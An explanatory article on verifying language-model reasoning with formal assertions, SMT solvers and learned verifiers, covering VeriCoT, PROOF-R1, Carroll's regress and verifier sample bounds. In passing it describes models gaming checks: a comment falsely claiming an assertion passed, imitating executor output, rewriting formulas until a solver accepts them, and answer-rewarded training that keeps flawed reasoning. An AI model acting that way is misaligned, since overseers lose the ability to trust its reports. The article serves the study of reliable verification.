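# Checking reasoning in prose with formal assertions: why it needs an external executor, and what it cannot judge

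## Assertions, solvers and reasoning in prose

Checking reasoning with formal assertions means restating the claims of a written argument in a language with exact rules, then running a program that works out whether they hold. Mathematicians and software engineers have done this with proofs and programs for decades. People began applying it to ordinary prose more recently, with large language models, which are programs that generate text. These models now write out long step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question, mainly because it improves their answers. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that another model can also inspect this written reasoning for mistakes.

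### Right answers from wrong steps

Most evaluations check only the final answer, which is easy to compare with a key. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this misses. A document grants benefits to any child under 21 who lives with a parent. Charlie, born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. Suppose the model writes that Charlie is at most 15 that year. He is 17 or 18, so the step is false, but the model's answer that he qualifies is still right because all of these ages are under 21.

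Yeadon and colleagues looked for the same thing in much harder material. They gave 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult exam questions, to three models then at the frontier (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They then checked each of the 237 solutions for the first false step. Of these solutions, 130 had the right answer and no false steps, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer despite a false step.

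The answer did not depend on 22 of those 24 errors. Eight belonged to an exploratory detour or were mistakes that the model repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that left the requested answer unchanged. The argument did depend on the other two. One question asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute sits on the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, which is the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the added mass also lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the values come in identical pairs, but its count was correct because the two values that mattered, about 11.79 and 11.85, are both below 14.

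Other studies report rates much higher than two in 237, largely because they count different things. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts, where a model guesses, searches or recalls a formula instead of deriving the answer. In their simplest example, a model tries numbers in a quadratic equation until some fit, instead of solving it. On hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the share of correct answers that relied on shortcuts ranged across eleven models from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an old model that the team included as a weak reference. On easy problems, only 2.2% of solutions involved a shortcut.

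These figures are rough, since the panel of models that did the flagging agreed with human experts on about three quarters of solutions. They also include some reasoning that a logician would accept. In one flagged solution, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The match proves the answer, although the question's designers intended a different derivation.

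The gap has been even wider on problems that call for a full proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems, done with models that have long been superseded. Of the correct final answers from o3-mini, the best of these models, 14.3% came with a fully correct solution, and for several other models none did.

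The structure of a long chain of thought is part of the explanation. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced which steps feed into which others. In three reasoning models with public weights, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% fed into a right answer and 14.4% into a wrong one. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, documents another cause, in which the model relies at some step on something it memorised instead of the text, and this happens to agree with the correct answer. Of the chains with at least one step that went wrong in this or another way, 49.5% still ended correctly.

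Training on final answers does little to fix this. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "flawed positive" as an output with a correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step. Another model judged 20% to 40% of the correct outputs from three open models to be flawed positives. A common training method rewards a model whenever its final answer matches the reference answer, so flawed and sound solutions get the same reward. When Ding and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy rose steadily while the share of flawed positives stayed at around 30%.

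### Assertions in code and in logic

An assertion is a statement in a formal language that a program can evaluate as holding or failing. Programmers know it as a single line of code. The sentence "a 40-pound coat with a quarter off costs 30 pounds" becomes, in the programming language Python:

```python
assert 40 - 40 / 4 == 30
```

Python's reference manual defines such a line as shorthand for an instruction to raise an error if the expression is not true. If it is true, the program carries on, as Real Python's *Python's assert* explains. If the sentence had put the price at 35 pounds, the program would have stopped at this line. But if the user switches on optimisation, Python generates no code for the line, and a false assertion goes undetected. An assertion checks something only when a program, called the executor, evaluates it. The executor applies fixed rules to assertions and returns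 a verdict. It has to be outside the text, because describing a check does not carry it out.

The coat is an easy case because every number is known. "All engineers have access" is harder. A program could test each engineer on a staff list, but that would show only whether the rule is true of the list, not what follows from the rule, and most reasoning in prose concerns what follows from what.

First-order logic can express this. A predicate is a property or relation that may or may not hold for particular things. For example, Engineer(alex) means that Alex is an engineer. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". A quantifier specifies how many things a claim covers, with ∀x for "every x" and ∃x for "at least one x". "All engineers have access" becomes ∀x (Engineer(x) → Access(x)). An if-then statement is false only when its condition is true and its consequence is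 false, so a person who is not a manager cannot break a rule about managers.

Premises entail a conclusion when no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) writes this as S ⊨ C, for a set of premises S and a conclusion C, and gives a mechanical test for it. The test adds the negated conclusion, ¬C, to the premises and checks whether all of these statements can be true together. If they can, the statements are satisfiable, and the situation that satisfies them is a counterexample to the inference. If they cannot, the statements are unsatisfiable, so no counterexample exists and the premises entail the conclusion.

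### One example by hand

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, contrast a good and a bad inference about an employee called Alex. A version of their case needs four premises:

- All engineers have access: ∀x (Engineer(x) → Access(x))
- All managers have access: ∀x (Manager(x) → Access(x))
- Alex is an engineer: Engineer(alex)
- Alex is not a manager: ¬Manager(alex)

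Suppose a chain of thought contains the sentence "Alex has access, being an engineer". Its stated grounds are the rule about engineers and the fact that Alex is one. With the negated conclusion added, the test is whether this can be true:

∀x (Engineer(x) → Access(x)) ∧ Engineer(alex) ∧ ¬Access(alex)

The rule gives every engineer access, and Alex is an engineer, so Alex has access. The last part of the formula is the negation of that conclusion, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the inference holds.

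Now suppose the sentence is "Alex lacks access, not being a manager". Its stated grounds are the rule about managers and the fact that Alex is not one. The conclusion is ¬Access(alex), so its negation is simply Access(alex):

∀x (Manager(x) → Access(x)) ∧ ¬Manager(alex) ∧ Access(alex)

This can be true in a company whose only employee is Alex, who is not a manager and has access. The rule about managers holds there because the company has no manager to break it. That company is a counterexample to the inference. Logicians call the mistake denying the antecedent, which means concluding "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A".

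So the stated grounds do not support the conclusion. Whether the conclusion is actually wrong depends on the other premises. Given that Alex is not a manager, four situations remain:

| Alex is an engineer | Alex has access | Rule about managers | Rule about engineers | Fits all four premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | holds | holds | yes |
| yes | no | holds | broken | no |
| no | yes | holds | holds | no |
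| no | no | holds | holds | no |

The stated grounds allow every row, and Alex has access in two of them. The full premises allow only the top row, where Alex has access, so they contradict "Alex lacks access". A program can confirm this by adding that sentence, without negating it, to the full premises and finding the result unsatisfiable.

Feng and colleagues classify each step of a chain of thought by whether what the model has already established entails it, contradicts it, or does neither. Even specialists can easily misjudge the difference between "contradicts" and "does neither". Feng and colleagues write that their check would catch "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction. But the rule they supply sets only an upper limit on a person's age, the current year minus the year of birth. By that rule Charlie is 18 or younger, so he could be ten, and the verdict should be "neither". Getting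 a contradiction would take another premise that sets a lower limit.

A step can also follow from the full set of premises but not from the ones it cites. Ansari and Liza describe a human-written derivation which concludes that some German politician sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The annotator cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both, but left out the premise that he was German and a politician. The conclusion still holds, whereas in the Alex example it was wrong.

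If the premises contradict each other, the test passes any conclusion, because no situation makes all the premises true, and so none makes them true and the conclusion false. For example, if "Alex lacks access" is added to the four premises above, the test passes "Alex is a manager" and any other sentence. Ansari and Liza therefore check separately whether the premises can all be true together, and they do not count a pass that comes from inconsistent premises.

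### Valid arguments and true premises

An argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, whether or not the premises are true. Suppose the company has suspended some engineers' accounts. "All engineers have access" is then false, but the inference from it to "Alex has access" is still valid, even though Alex may be locked out. Philosophers call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true, and only a sound argument guarantees a true conclusion. "Alex lacks access, not being a manager" is invalid even in a company where Alex does lack access, just as the step about Charlie's age was faulty even though it reached the right answer.

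An executor that tests entailment determines whether an argument is valid, but not whether its premises are true. Feng and colleagues give the example of a check that lists "the sky is purple" among the premises a reader must accept. The argument may be valid, but no reader should accept it. The executor also tests formulas rather than sentences, so its result applies to the prose only if each formula means the same as the sentence it represents.

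### Kinds of executor

Executors differ in the assertions they can decide.

- An interpreter, such as Python's, decides assertions whose values it can compute, like a sum or a condition on every entry in a finite list.
- An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), such as Z3, decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true together, though it may return "unknown" when the formulas contain quantifiers.
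- A logic-programming engine, such as Prolog, decides whether it can derive a queried statement from a stock of facts and if-then rules.
- An ontology reasoner, such as HermiT, works from definitions of categories and decides whether one category falls within another, or whether a given individual belongs to it.
- A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, decides whether a formal proof establishes its theorem, which may come from almost any part of mathematics, but someone or something has to supply the proof.

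The choice of executor can change the verdict. If a Prolog program contains the rule that managers have access and a list of managers without Alex on it, Prolog answers no when asked whether Alex has access. Its form of negation treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so the program also accepts "Alex does not have access", the conclusion to which the one-person company was a counterexample. Z3, given the same rule and the fact that Alex is not a manager, finds that Alex may or may not have access. Prolog's convention suits a complete staff database, where anyone missing from the list of managers is not a manager, but it suits an argument in prose poorly, because the writer has usually stated only some of the relevant facts.

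## Why an assertion needs a program outside the text

All of these executors are outside the argument they check. The logician Lewis Carroll described what goes wrong when a writer tries to replace them by stating the argument's rules along with its claims and naming the rule behind every step. His short dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895.

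### Carroll's regress

Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a small piece of Euclid's geometry, with two premises and a conclusion:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It challenges Achilles to force it by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant C, and it agrees to do so once he has written C in his notebook.

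Achilles now has three premises, A, B and C, and says that Z follows from them. But that is another claim, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that someone could accept A, B and C and still doubt D. Achilles writes down D and the Tortoise grants it, but Achilles then needs E, the claim that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

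Adding a premise never completes the inference, because somebody still has to draw the conclusion from the longer list. C describes the step from A and B to Z, but as a premise it is only another sentence. Getting from A, B and C to Z takes a rule called modus ponens, which lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Writing that rule down as D only adds another "if … then" sentence, and using it takes modus ponens again.

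By the definition of entailment, if A and B entail Z, then C is true in every possible situation. C is therefore unnecessary, since adding it to the premises rules nothing out and does not change a solver's verdict. But when the premises do not entail the conclusion, adding a premise of this kind makes an invalid inference valid. For example, the inference that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager is invalid, but it becomes valid with the added premise "if all managers have access and Alex is not a manager, then Alex lacks access". Any argument will pass if its author may add such a premise, so a checking procedure has to examine the premises that a model supplies to fill a gap.

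### What the regress shows

Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime. Philosophers have since drawn several lessons from it. The usual one, as Engel (2005) reports in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, is that a rule of inference is not a premise. A premise is a claim in an argument, while a rule governs what a reasoner may do with the claims. If Achilles keeps the rule off his list of premises, the regress never starts. Carroll gave a similar explanation to the editor of *Mind*, writing that the truth of the "if" part, the truth of the "then" part and the validity of the step between them are three distinct propositions.

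Gilbert Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of logic is a skill that no amount of factual knowledge can replace. In *Knowing how to reason logically*, Besson (2025) argues that this account is inadequate, partly because it fails to explain how ordinary reasoners use their knowledge of logic. Max Black thought the Tortoise's position makes no sense, because a person who accepts "P" and "if P then Q" but refuses to accept "Q" has not understood "if".

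W. V. Quine used the regress to argue against the theory that logical truths hold by convention. The conventions would have to be general, so deriving any particular logical truth from them would require an inference, and that inference would need the logic that the conventions were supposed to provide.

Saul Kripke gave a related argument in 1974, which Boghossian and Wright (2024) discuss in *Kripke, Quine, the "Adoption Problem" and the Empirical Conception of Logic*. Imagine someone who cannot get from "all ravens are black" to "this raven is black". Telling him that every universal statement implies each of its instances does not help, because that is itself a universal statement, and he would have to infer an instance from it. Boghossian and Wright think this version rests on disputable assumptions, such as that following a rule always means inferring something from a statement of it,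 but they defend a revised version for some basic rules. They also accept that hearing a rule might cause a person to start following it. Similarly, a language model comes to follow many rules of inference after training on text that states and uses them.

Besson (2016), in *Norms, reasons and reasoning*, doubts that the regress shows anything substantial about how knowing a principle relates to reasoning from it, unless one adds contentious assumptions.

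Written assertions raise a much simpler problem than the one these philosophers are arguing about. A text can contain a claim, the rule for testing it and a statement that the claim passed, even if nobody has applied the rule. But the regress does not show that a computer program has to apply it. A mathematician who reads a proof applies rules of inference, and a language model may do so too. An executor's rules are also written down, in its source code. They escape the regress because a processor runs the code without needing a further rule for applying it, although the code may still be wrong.

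### What running the check adds

Suppose a model puts the price of the discounted coat at 35 pounds instead of 30, and then writes:

```python
assert 40 - 40 / 4 == 35
# The assertion passes.
```

The second line is a comment, which Python ignores. If no program runs the first line, the false price goes uncorrected, and the comment beneath it falsely reports that the check succeeded. If asked to look again, the model writes another sentence by the same process that produced the mistake. The new sentence may well be right, particularly for a sum this easy, but nothing guarantees it. To check the assertion, other software has to take it out of the text, pass it to Python and record the result. The record has to come from that software because a model can also convincingly imitate Python's output.

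An executor applies rules that its developers fixed before the argument was written. Python evaluates `30 == 35` as false, however fluent the accompanying explanation is. The verdict is also repeatable, so a reader can check it by running the same formula with the same version and settings. Time limits weaken this slightly, since a solver may finish on a fast machine and time out on a slow one, but a solver that times out returns "unknown" rather than the opposite verdict.

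The executor is also independent of the author. It receives only a formula, not the author's confidence or the answer the author hoped to reach. The formula itself is not independent in this way, because a language model usually writes it, often the same model whose reasoning is being tested.

When an inference fails, a solver can often supply a counterexample. For the bad inference about Alex, it can return the one-person company, and a reader can confirm by hand that this company satisfies the premises but not the conclusion, without trusting the solver. A proof assistant provides less when it rejects a proof. It reports where the proof failed, but the theorem may still be true.

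### A second model as the checker

The alternative is to have a language model judge the reasoning directly. This avoids translation and the risk that a formula means something different from the original sentence. It also covers far more material. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that program code cannot represent many kinds of reasoning, such as quantifiers like "for all", moral reasoning and the word "likely". First-order logic does handle "for all", but the other two are much harder to formalise. A model can also use common knowledge that a question leaves out. If a problem asks how many apples someone eats in November at four a day, a solver, unlike a model, needs to be given the premise that November has 30 days.

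Ling and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have since surpassed. They first gave it whole chains of thought and asked whether the reasoning was correct. They used 50 valid chains and 50 flawed ones for each of six sets of problems, which covered arithmetic, dates and manipulating letters. The model approved 97% of the valid chains but recognised only 7% of the flawed ones, so its overall accuracy was 52%, about chance.

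The researchers suspected that irrelevant material was distracting the model, and designed a format called Natural Program to remove it. The model first lists the facts in the question as numbered premises, then writes its reasoning as numbered steps, each citing the premises and earlier steps it uses. To check a step, the researchers start a separate query that contains only the step and the statements it cites, and ask for a "yes" or "no". A chain of reasoning passes if every step passes.

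With this method the model approved 85% of valid chains and caught 54% of flawed ones, an overall accuracy of 69%. Accuracy was only 57% when the query included all the earlier material instead of just the cited statements. The method did not help with a task that involves listing the last letters of several words in a row, where each step depends on all the earlier ones, and it caught 6% of flawed chains there. Unclear replies such as "not applicable" also counted as approval, which made chains more likely to pass.

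Half of the chains in this test were flawed. At the overall rates, 46 flawed chains passed for every 85 valid ones, so about 35% of the approved chains contained a mistake. With whole-chain checking, the figure would be 49%.

Ling and colleagues sampled ten chains of reasoning per problem, discarded those that failed the checks, and took a vote among the rest. This filtering lowered final-answer accuracy on all six problem sets, by about one percentage point at most. They attribute the drop partly to discarded chains that had the right answer but contained a faulty step. In one such chain, the model correctly subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from 0.81 but cited only the premise that gives the 0.35.

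A solver would miss some mistakes too. One question asked how many pennies Melanie has, meaning coins. The model took "pennies" as a unit of money, converted her 10 quarters into 250 pennies and added her 17 pennies to get 267. The model's check did not catch this, and a solver wouldn't either if the formula contained the same misreading, because 10 × 25 + 17 is 267.

Using models as checkers has since become standard in strong systems. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) note in *Verify to Amplify* that learned verifiers, models that check other models' output, contributed to gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and to solutions of research problems in mathematics. Models are still less dependable at judging the method behind an answer, as the panel of models that flagged shortcuts for Ren and colleagues showed. However, deciding what counts as a shortcut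 is a vaguer task than finding a false step.

### What a learned verifier can guarantee

Success on past examples does not by itself show how reliable a verifier will be on new ones. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) worked out what training can guarantee in principle. Their verifier takes a problem and the steps so far, and judges whether the latest step is legitimate. It checks each step in order, and the first step it rejects marks the error. Training selects a verifier from a set H of candidates, and the main results assume that H contains a perfect one.

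In the simplest case, the training data are chains with the first faulty step marked, if there is one. The learner picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on them. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of all chains gets through m random examples unscathed with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The chance that any such bad candidate survives is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, where |H| is the number of candidates. To push this below a chosen limit δ, it is enough to have

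m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 1%, this comes to about 1,840 examples. A thousand times as many candidates would add only about 690. But a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion candidate settings, so the formula requires about a trillion labelled chains. Networks often learn from far fewer, but this formula does not guarantee that they will.

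The guarantee also covers only new chains of the same kind as the training data. If a model is told that its fourth step failed, it can rewrite the step until a chain passes. The rewritten chains may differ from any in the training data, and the model keeps one because it passed. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a "trustable" verifier, which on most problems rejects every faulty chain, however it was produced. The amount of training data this requires depends on how many correct solutions a problem has. The table uses the same million candidates, with ε and δ at 1% in the first two rows.

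| Training data | What the verifier achieves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with the first error marked | Errs on at most 1% of new chains of the same kind | About 1,840 are enough |
| Problems with all their correct chains, of which there are few | On 99% of new problems, accepts all the correct chains and no others | About 1,840 problems are enough |
| Problems with one random correct chain out of many | On most new problems, accepts at least half of the correct chains and no faulty ones | In the worst case, 250,000 are not enough |

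In the second row, "correct" means matching a solution from a reference solver, so the verifier may reject a legitimate argument that the reference solver would not have produced. The third row is closer to ordinary prose, where people can argue for the same conclusion in many ways. For that case, Balcan and colleagues give a method that never accepts a faulty chain. It approves a chain only if every candidate verifier that fits the training data approves it, and the number of examples it may need grows in proportion to the number of candidates rather than to the logarithm of that number.

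Learning needs far fewer examples if the candidate verifiers have a suitable structure. Suppose there are n possible reasoning steps and each candidate permits some subset of them. There are 2^n candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n, because the learner can permit just the steps it has found in correct chains. Such a verifier is close to a formal checker with a fixed list of allowed steps.

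Balcan and colleagues (2026) study the loop in which a model revises its work in response to the verifier. Without assuming that chains come from a fixed source, they count the verifier's mistakes over any sequence of chains, with an expert correcting each mistake. If the verifier is allowed both to accept bad steps and to reject good ones, it need not make more mistakes than roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers, or about 20 for a million candidates. But for some sets of a million candidates, a verifier that must never accept a bad step can make 999,999 mistakes, all rejections of good steps. Allowing one wrong acceptance can reduce the total for such a set to one.

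Accepting a bad step usually does more harm than rejecting a good one, because the model can retry a rejected step. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model has an even chance of getting each one right. Without a verifier, it will produce a correct solution about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier that lets it retry each step, it would finish after an average of 40 attempts at individual steps. If a verifier accepts a bad step, every later step builds on the mistake.

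### A verifier's approval and a solver's

A learned verifier's approval is statistical evidence about the sentences themselves. Its strength depends on how common errors are, how closely the chain of reasoning resembles the verifier's training data and how many attempts the author made. If a verifier passes 5% of flawed chains and its mistakes on different chains are independent, a model that submits 20 flawed chains has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. The same verifier may repeat its mistake on a second check, and a different model trained on similar text may make the same one.

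When a correctly working solver finds that the premises and the negated conclusion are jointly unsatisfiable, the premises entail the conclusion. This holds however unusual the argument is and however many attempts failed before it, and the solver needs no training on similar arguments. But the result applies only to the formulas. If a model keeps revising its translation until the solver accepts it, the final formula will be valid but may no longer match the prose. The solver cannot detect this mismatch, so a person or another model still has to compare the formula with the sentence.

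## How one step of prose is checked

Most sentences in a chain of thought leave out something a solver needs. At each step, Feng and colleagues' system, VeriCoT, therefore translates the sentence into a formula and looks for unstated premises from which the formula would follow. Language models do both jobs, and the solver Z3 runs the logical tests.

### VeriCoT's procedure

VeriCoT takes the steps in order and keeps a growing set of established formulas, which is empty at the start. For each step, it does the following:

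1. **Translate the step.** A model writes the sentence as a formula, using the vocabulary of the earlier formulas (their names for things, properties and relations).
2. **Extend the vocabulary if needed.** If part of the sentence has no matching name, the model declares new ones and tries again, up to three times. If that fails, VeriCoT records the step as "untranslatable" and moves on.
3. **Test for contradiction.** If the established formulas entail the negation of the step, VeriCoT records a "contradiction" and moves on.
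4. **Test for entailment.** If the established formulas entail the step, it passes and joins them.
5. **Look for supporting premises.** Otherwise, a model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and translates them in the same way. VeriCoT discards any that contradict the established formulas.
6. **Test for entailment again.** If the step follows with the help of the new premises, it passes. If not, VeriCoT records it as "ungrounded".

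The chain is valid only if every step passes. VeriCoT then returns the premises it used and where each came from, so a reader can see the argument's assumptions.

One of the untranslatable steps comes from a question about tax law. The model wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications", but VeriCoT's logical language cannot express possibility. The model dropped the sentence after it was told of the error, and its answer did not need it.

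### The Charlie example

Feng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Charlie's benefit claim, which takes four steps. The first is "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob":

birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)

Nothing has been established yet, so this step isn't entailed. The model finds a supporting premise in the question. The premise is identical to the step, so the entailment is trivial, as it is whenever a step only repeats the question. The step's support depends on whether the question contains the premise, which VeriCoT can ask a judge model to check.

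The second step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023":

age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

The vocabulary has no name for a person's age, so the model adds one. To Z3, "age" is an arbitrary label with no connection to "birthYear", and as far as the formulas go Charlie could be 90. The step is therefore neither entailed nor contradicted. The model then supplies a premise from common sense, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth:

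∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x))

This is the second entailment test in the language that Z3 reads, leaving out the facts about Bob:

```
(declare-sort Person 0)
(declare-const charlie Person)
(declare-fun birthYear (Person) Int)
(declare-fun age (Person Int) Int)
(assert (= (birthYear charlie) 2005))
(assert (forall ((x Person) (y Int))
  (<= (age x y) (- y (birthYear x)))))
(assert (not (<= (age charlie 2023) 18)))
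(check-sat)
```

The first four lines declare the vocabulary. The next two assertions are the premises, and the last is the negated step. For Charlie in 2023, the general premise gives an age of at most 2023 − 2005 = 18, but the negated step makes him older than 18. The assertions are unsatisfiable together, so the step passes.

The third step is "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies":

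∀x ((age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x))

The source document's rule is broader than the step's, with "age(x, 2023) < 21" in place of "age(x, 2023) ≤ 18". Everyone aged 18 or younger is also under 21, so the document's rule entails the step's. If the document contained no such rule, the step would be ungrounded.

The last step, Qualifies(charlie), needs no new premises. Charlie is at most 18 and lives with a parent, and the rule covers everyone who meets those two conditions.

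### "At most 15"

If the second step had given Charlie's age as "at most 15", the correct verdict would be "ungrounded" rather than the contradiction that Feng and colleagues expect, because their premise about ages sets no lower limit.

Suppose a model also supplied a premise that sets one:

∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1)

This makes Charlie at least 17, which contradicts the claim. But VeriCoT tests for contradiction before it looks for premises, and the published algorithm does not repeat that test afterwards. If VeriCoT found the lower limit only while looking for premises, it would still return "ungrounded". It would report a contradiction only if an earlier step had already established the limit.

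"Ungrounded" can therefore cover false claims as well as unsupported ones. Feng and colleagues print a real chain about a puzzle in which the mouse eats the tiger and the rabbit eats the dog. The model's output included, in passing, the claim that nothing else eats anything, and in the formula for this claim the mouse and the tiger are the only pair in which one eats the other. The claim is false because the rabbit eats the dog, but VeriCoT had not yet extracted that fact as a premise, so it reported the claim as ungrounded.

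### PROOF-R1's stricter steps

PROOF-R1 (Zhang et al.), a method for training models to write proofs, uses a stricter procedure. Its problems come with the premises and possible answers already formalized alongside the English. This removes two of VeriCoT's main sources of error, translating the premises and guessing the missing ones. However, PROOF-R1 does not show how to check an argument about an ordinary document, for which nobody has written the formulas.

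The model first reasons in free prose, then writes a list of formal steps. The checker examines only the list, so it can miss mistakes in the prose. Each step states one conclusion, the premises or earlier steps it relies on, and one rule of inference.

One problem asks whether a man called Alonzo harms animals. It has five premises:

- p1: Alonzo either helps animals or harms them, but not both.
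- p2: Alonzo has compassion.
- p3: Alonzo loves wildlife.
- p4: Anyone who loves wildlife and provides care helps animals.
- p5: Anyone who feels empathy or has compassion provides care.

The trained model wrote this proof, shown here in English:

| Step | Relies on | Conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | p2, p5 | Alonzo provides care | From "if A then B" and A, infer B |
| s2 | s1, p3 | Alonzo loves wildlife and provides care | From A and B, infer "A and B" |
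| s3 | s2, p4 | Alonzo helps animals | From "if A then B" and A, infer B |
| s4 | s3, p1 | Alonzo does not harm animals | From "A or B, but not both" and A, infer "not B" |
| Answer | s4 | Alonzo does not harm animals | Match the conclusion to an answer option |

The checker puts each step through four tests:

- **Format:** the step has all its parts.
- **Entailment:** Z3 finds that the cited formulas and the negated conclusion are unsatisfiable together. For s4, these are "Alonzo helps or harms animals, but not both", "Alonzo helps animals" and "Alonzo harms animals".
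- **Rule:** the step is an instance of the rule it names.
- **Progress:** the conclusion is not a repetition, a restatement of something the step cites, or a statement that is true in every situation.

During training, a step scores 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if it fails the entailment test, 0.3 if it passes that test but fails the rule or progress test, and 1 if it passes everything.

A later step may rely on a conclusion only if the checker accepted it. In another problem, the premises include that a man called Jayceon has no raw talent, and that he either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. He must therefore be dedicated. Before training, the model concluded that he is not dedicated and cited this in its next step, which gave the wrong answer. The checker rejected the conclusion, and then the next step for relying on it.

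VeriCoT is less strict here. Its published algorithm adds an ungrounded step's formula to the established set, where it can support later steps. The chain as a whole still fails, but the verdicts on later steps may rest on an unsupported claim.

### Why entailment is not enough

The entailment test puts no limit on the size of a step. Alonzo's proof could consist of one step that cites all five premises and concludes that he does not harm animals, and it would pass because the premises entail the conclusion. Likewise, a writer could state the axioms of arithmetic and conclude in one step that there are infinitely many primes. When a solver confirms a leap like this, the reasoning comes from the solver, and the text contains only the premises and the conclusion. If the leap is too hard, the solver returns "unknown" or runs out of time. The largest step that passes therefore depends on what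 the solver can prove, which may be far more or far less than a reader can work out.

PROOF-R1's rule test is meant to prevent such leaps. Its list has eight rules of inference, each permitting a small move, such as going from "A or B" and "not A" to B. No single rule is supposed to lead from p1–p5 to the answer.

A single step can combine several inferences. Step s1 counts as one move, but a logician would count three: applying the general rule p5 to Alonzo, going from "has compassion" to "feels empathy or has compassion", and then inferring that he provides care. The checker accepts the step because the cited formulas need only entail what the rule requires, without matching its exact form.

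Read literally, the published definition of the test excludes nothing. For example, in the rule that infers B from "if A then B" and A, both A and B can stand for "Alonzo does not harm animals". "If A then A" is always true, and the five premises entail A, so going straight from the premises to the answer counts as one use of the rule. The program that Zhang and colleagues ran must be stricter than this, because it rejected some steps that had passed the entailment test.

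A rule test can also reject valid reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues tried their models on FOLIO, a collection of logic problems written by people, some valid steps used rules missing from the list, such as going from "all A are B" and "all B are C" to "all A are C". The team therefore added seven families of rules for "all" and "some". A step that fails the rule test may still be valid but skip something obvious or use an unlisted rule. Prose written for people often does both, so the test works best when a model writes its proof specifically for the checker.

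### Tracing the answer back

Because each step names what it relies on, a program can start at the answer and follow these links back to the premises. For the Jayceon problem, the trained model's answer relies on two intermediate steps and four of the six premises. One of the two unused premises is about somebody else.

If every step in this trace passes the entailment test, the premises entail the answer. The first step relies only on premises, so the premises entail its conclusion. Each later step relies on premises, earlier conclusions, or both, so the premises entail its conclusion too, up to and including the answer.

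Mistakes outside the trace do not affect this result. This matters for long chains of thought because Lee and colleagues found that most erroneous steps had no link to the final answer. VeriCoT, by contrast, fails a chain for any bad step, even one in a line of reasoning that was later abandoned.

A trace can also show good steps that the model never used. On one problem, the untrained model correctly derived a fact that would have helped settle the question, but did not use it and answered "uncertain". When PROOF-R1 rewards a correct answer, it credits only the steps in the trace.

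The trace shows only what the model declared. A step that cites a premise it does not need will still pass, because adding premises never undoes an entailment. Removing the premise and running the test again would show whether the step needs it.

### Contradictory premises

Any conclusion passes the entailment test if the premises contradict each other, and PROOF-R1 does not check that its premises are consistent. The rule test as published would not catch this, because contradictory formulas also entail whatever a rule requires.

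The remedy is a separate consistency test, like the one Ansari and Liza run. Testing the premises in the trace is enough to protect the answer. A contradiction elsewhere in the source would be a reason to distrust the source, but it would not affect the argument.

This test matters more for VeriCoT because a model supplies its premises as it goes along. VeriCoT checks each candidate premise against the established formulas. It also has to check the candidates together, since two premises can each be consistent with those formulas but contradict each other.

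The order of VeriCoT's tests gives some further protection. VeriCoT checks for a contradiction first, and a contradictory set also entails the negation of every claim, so VeriCoT would reject every later step.

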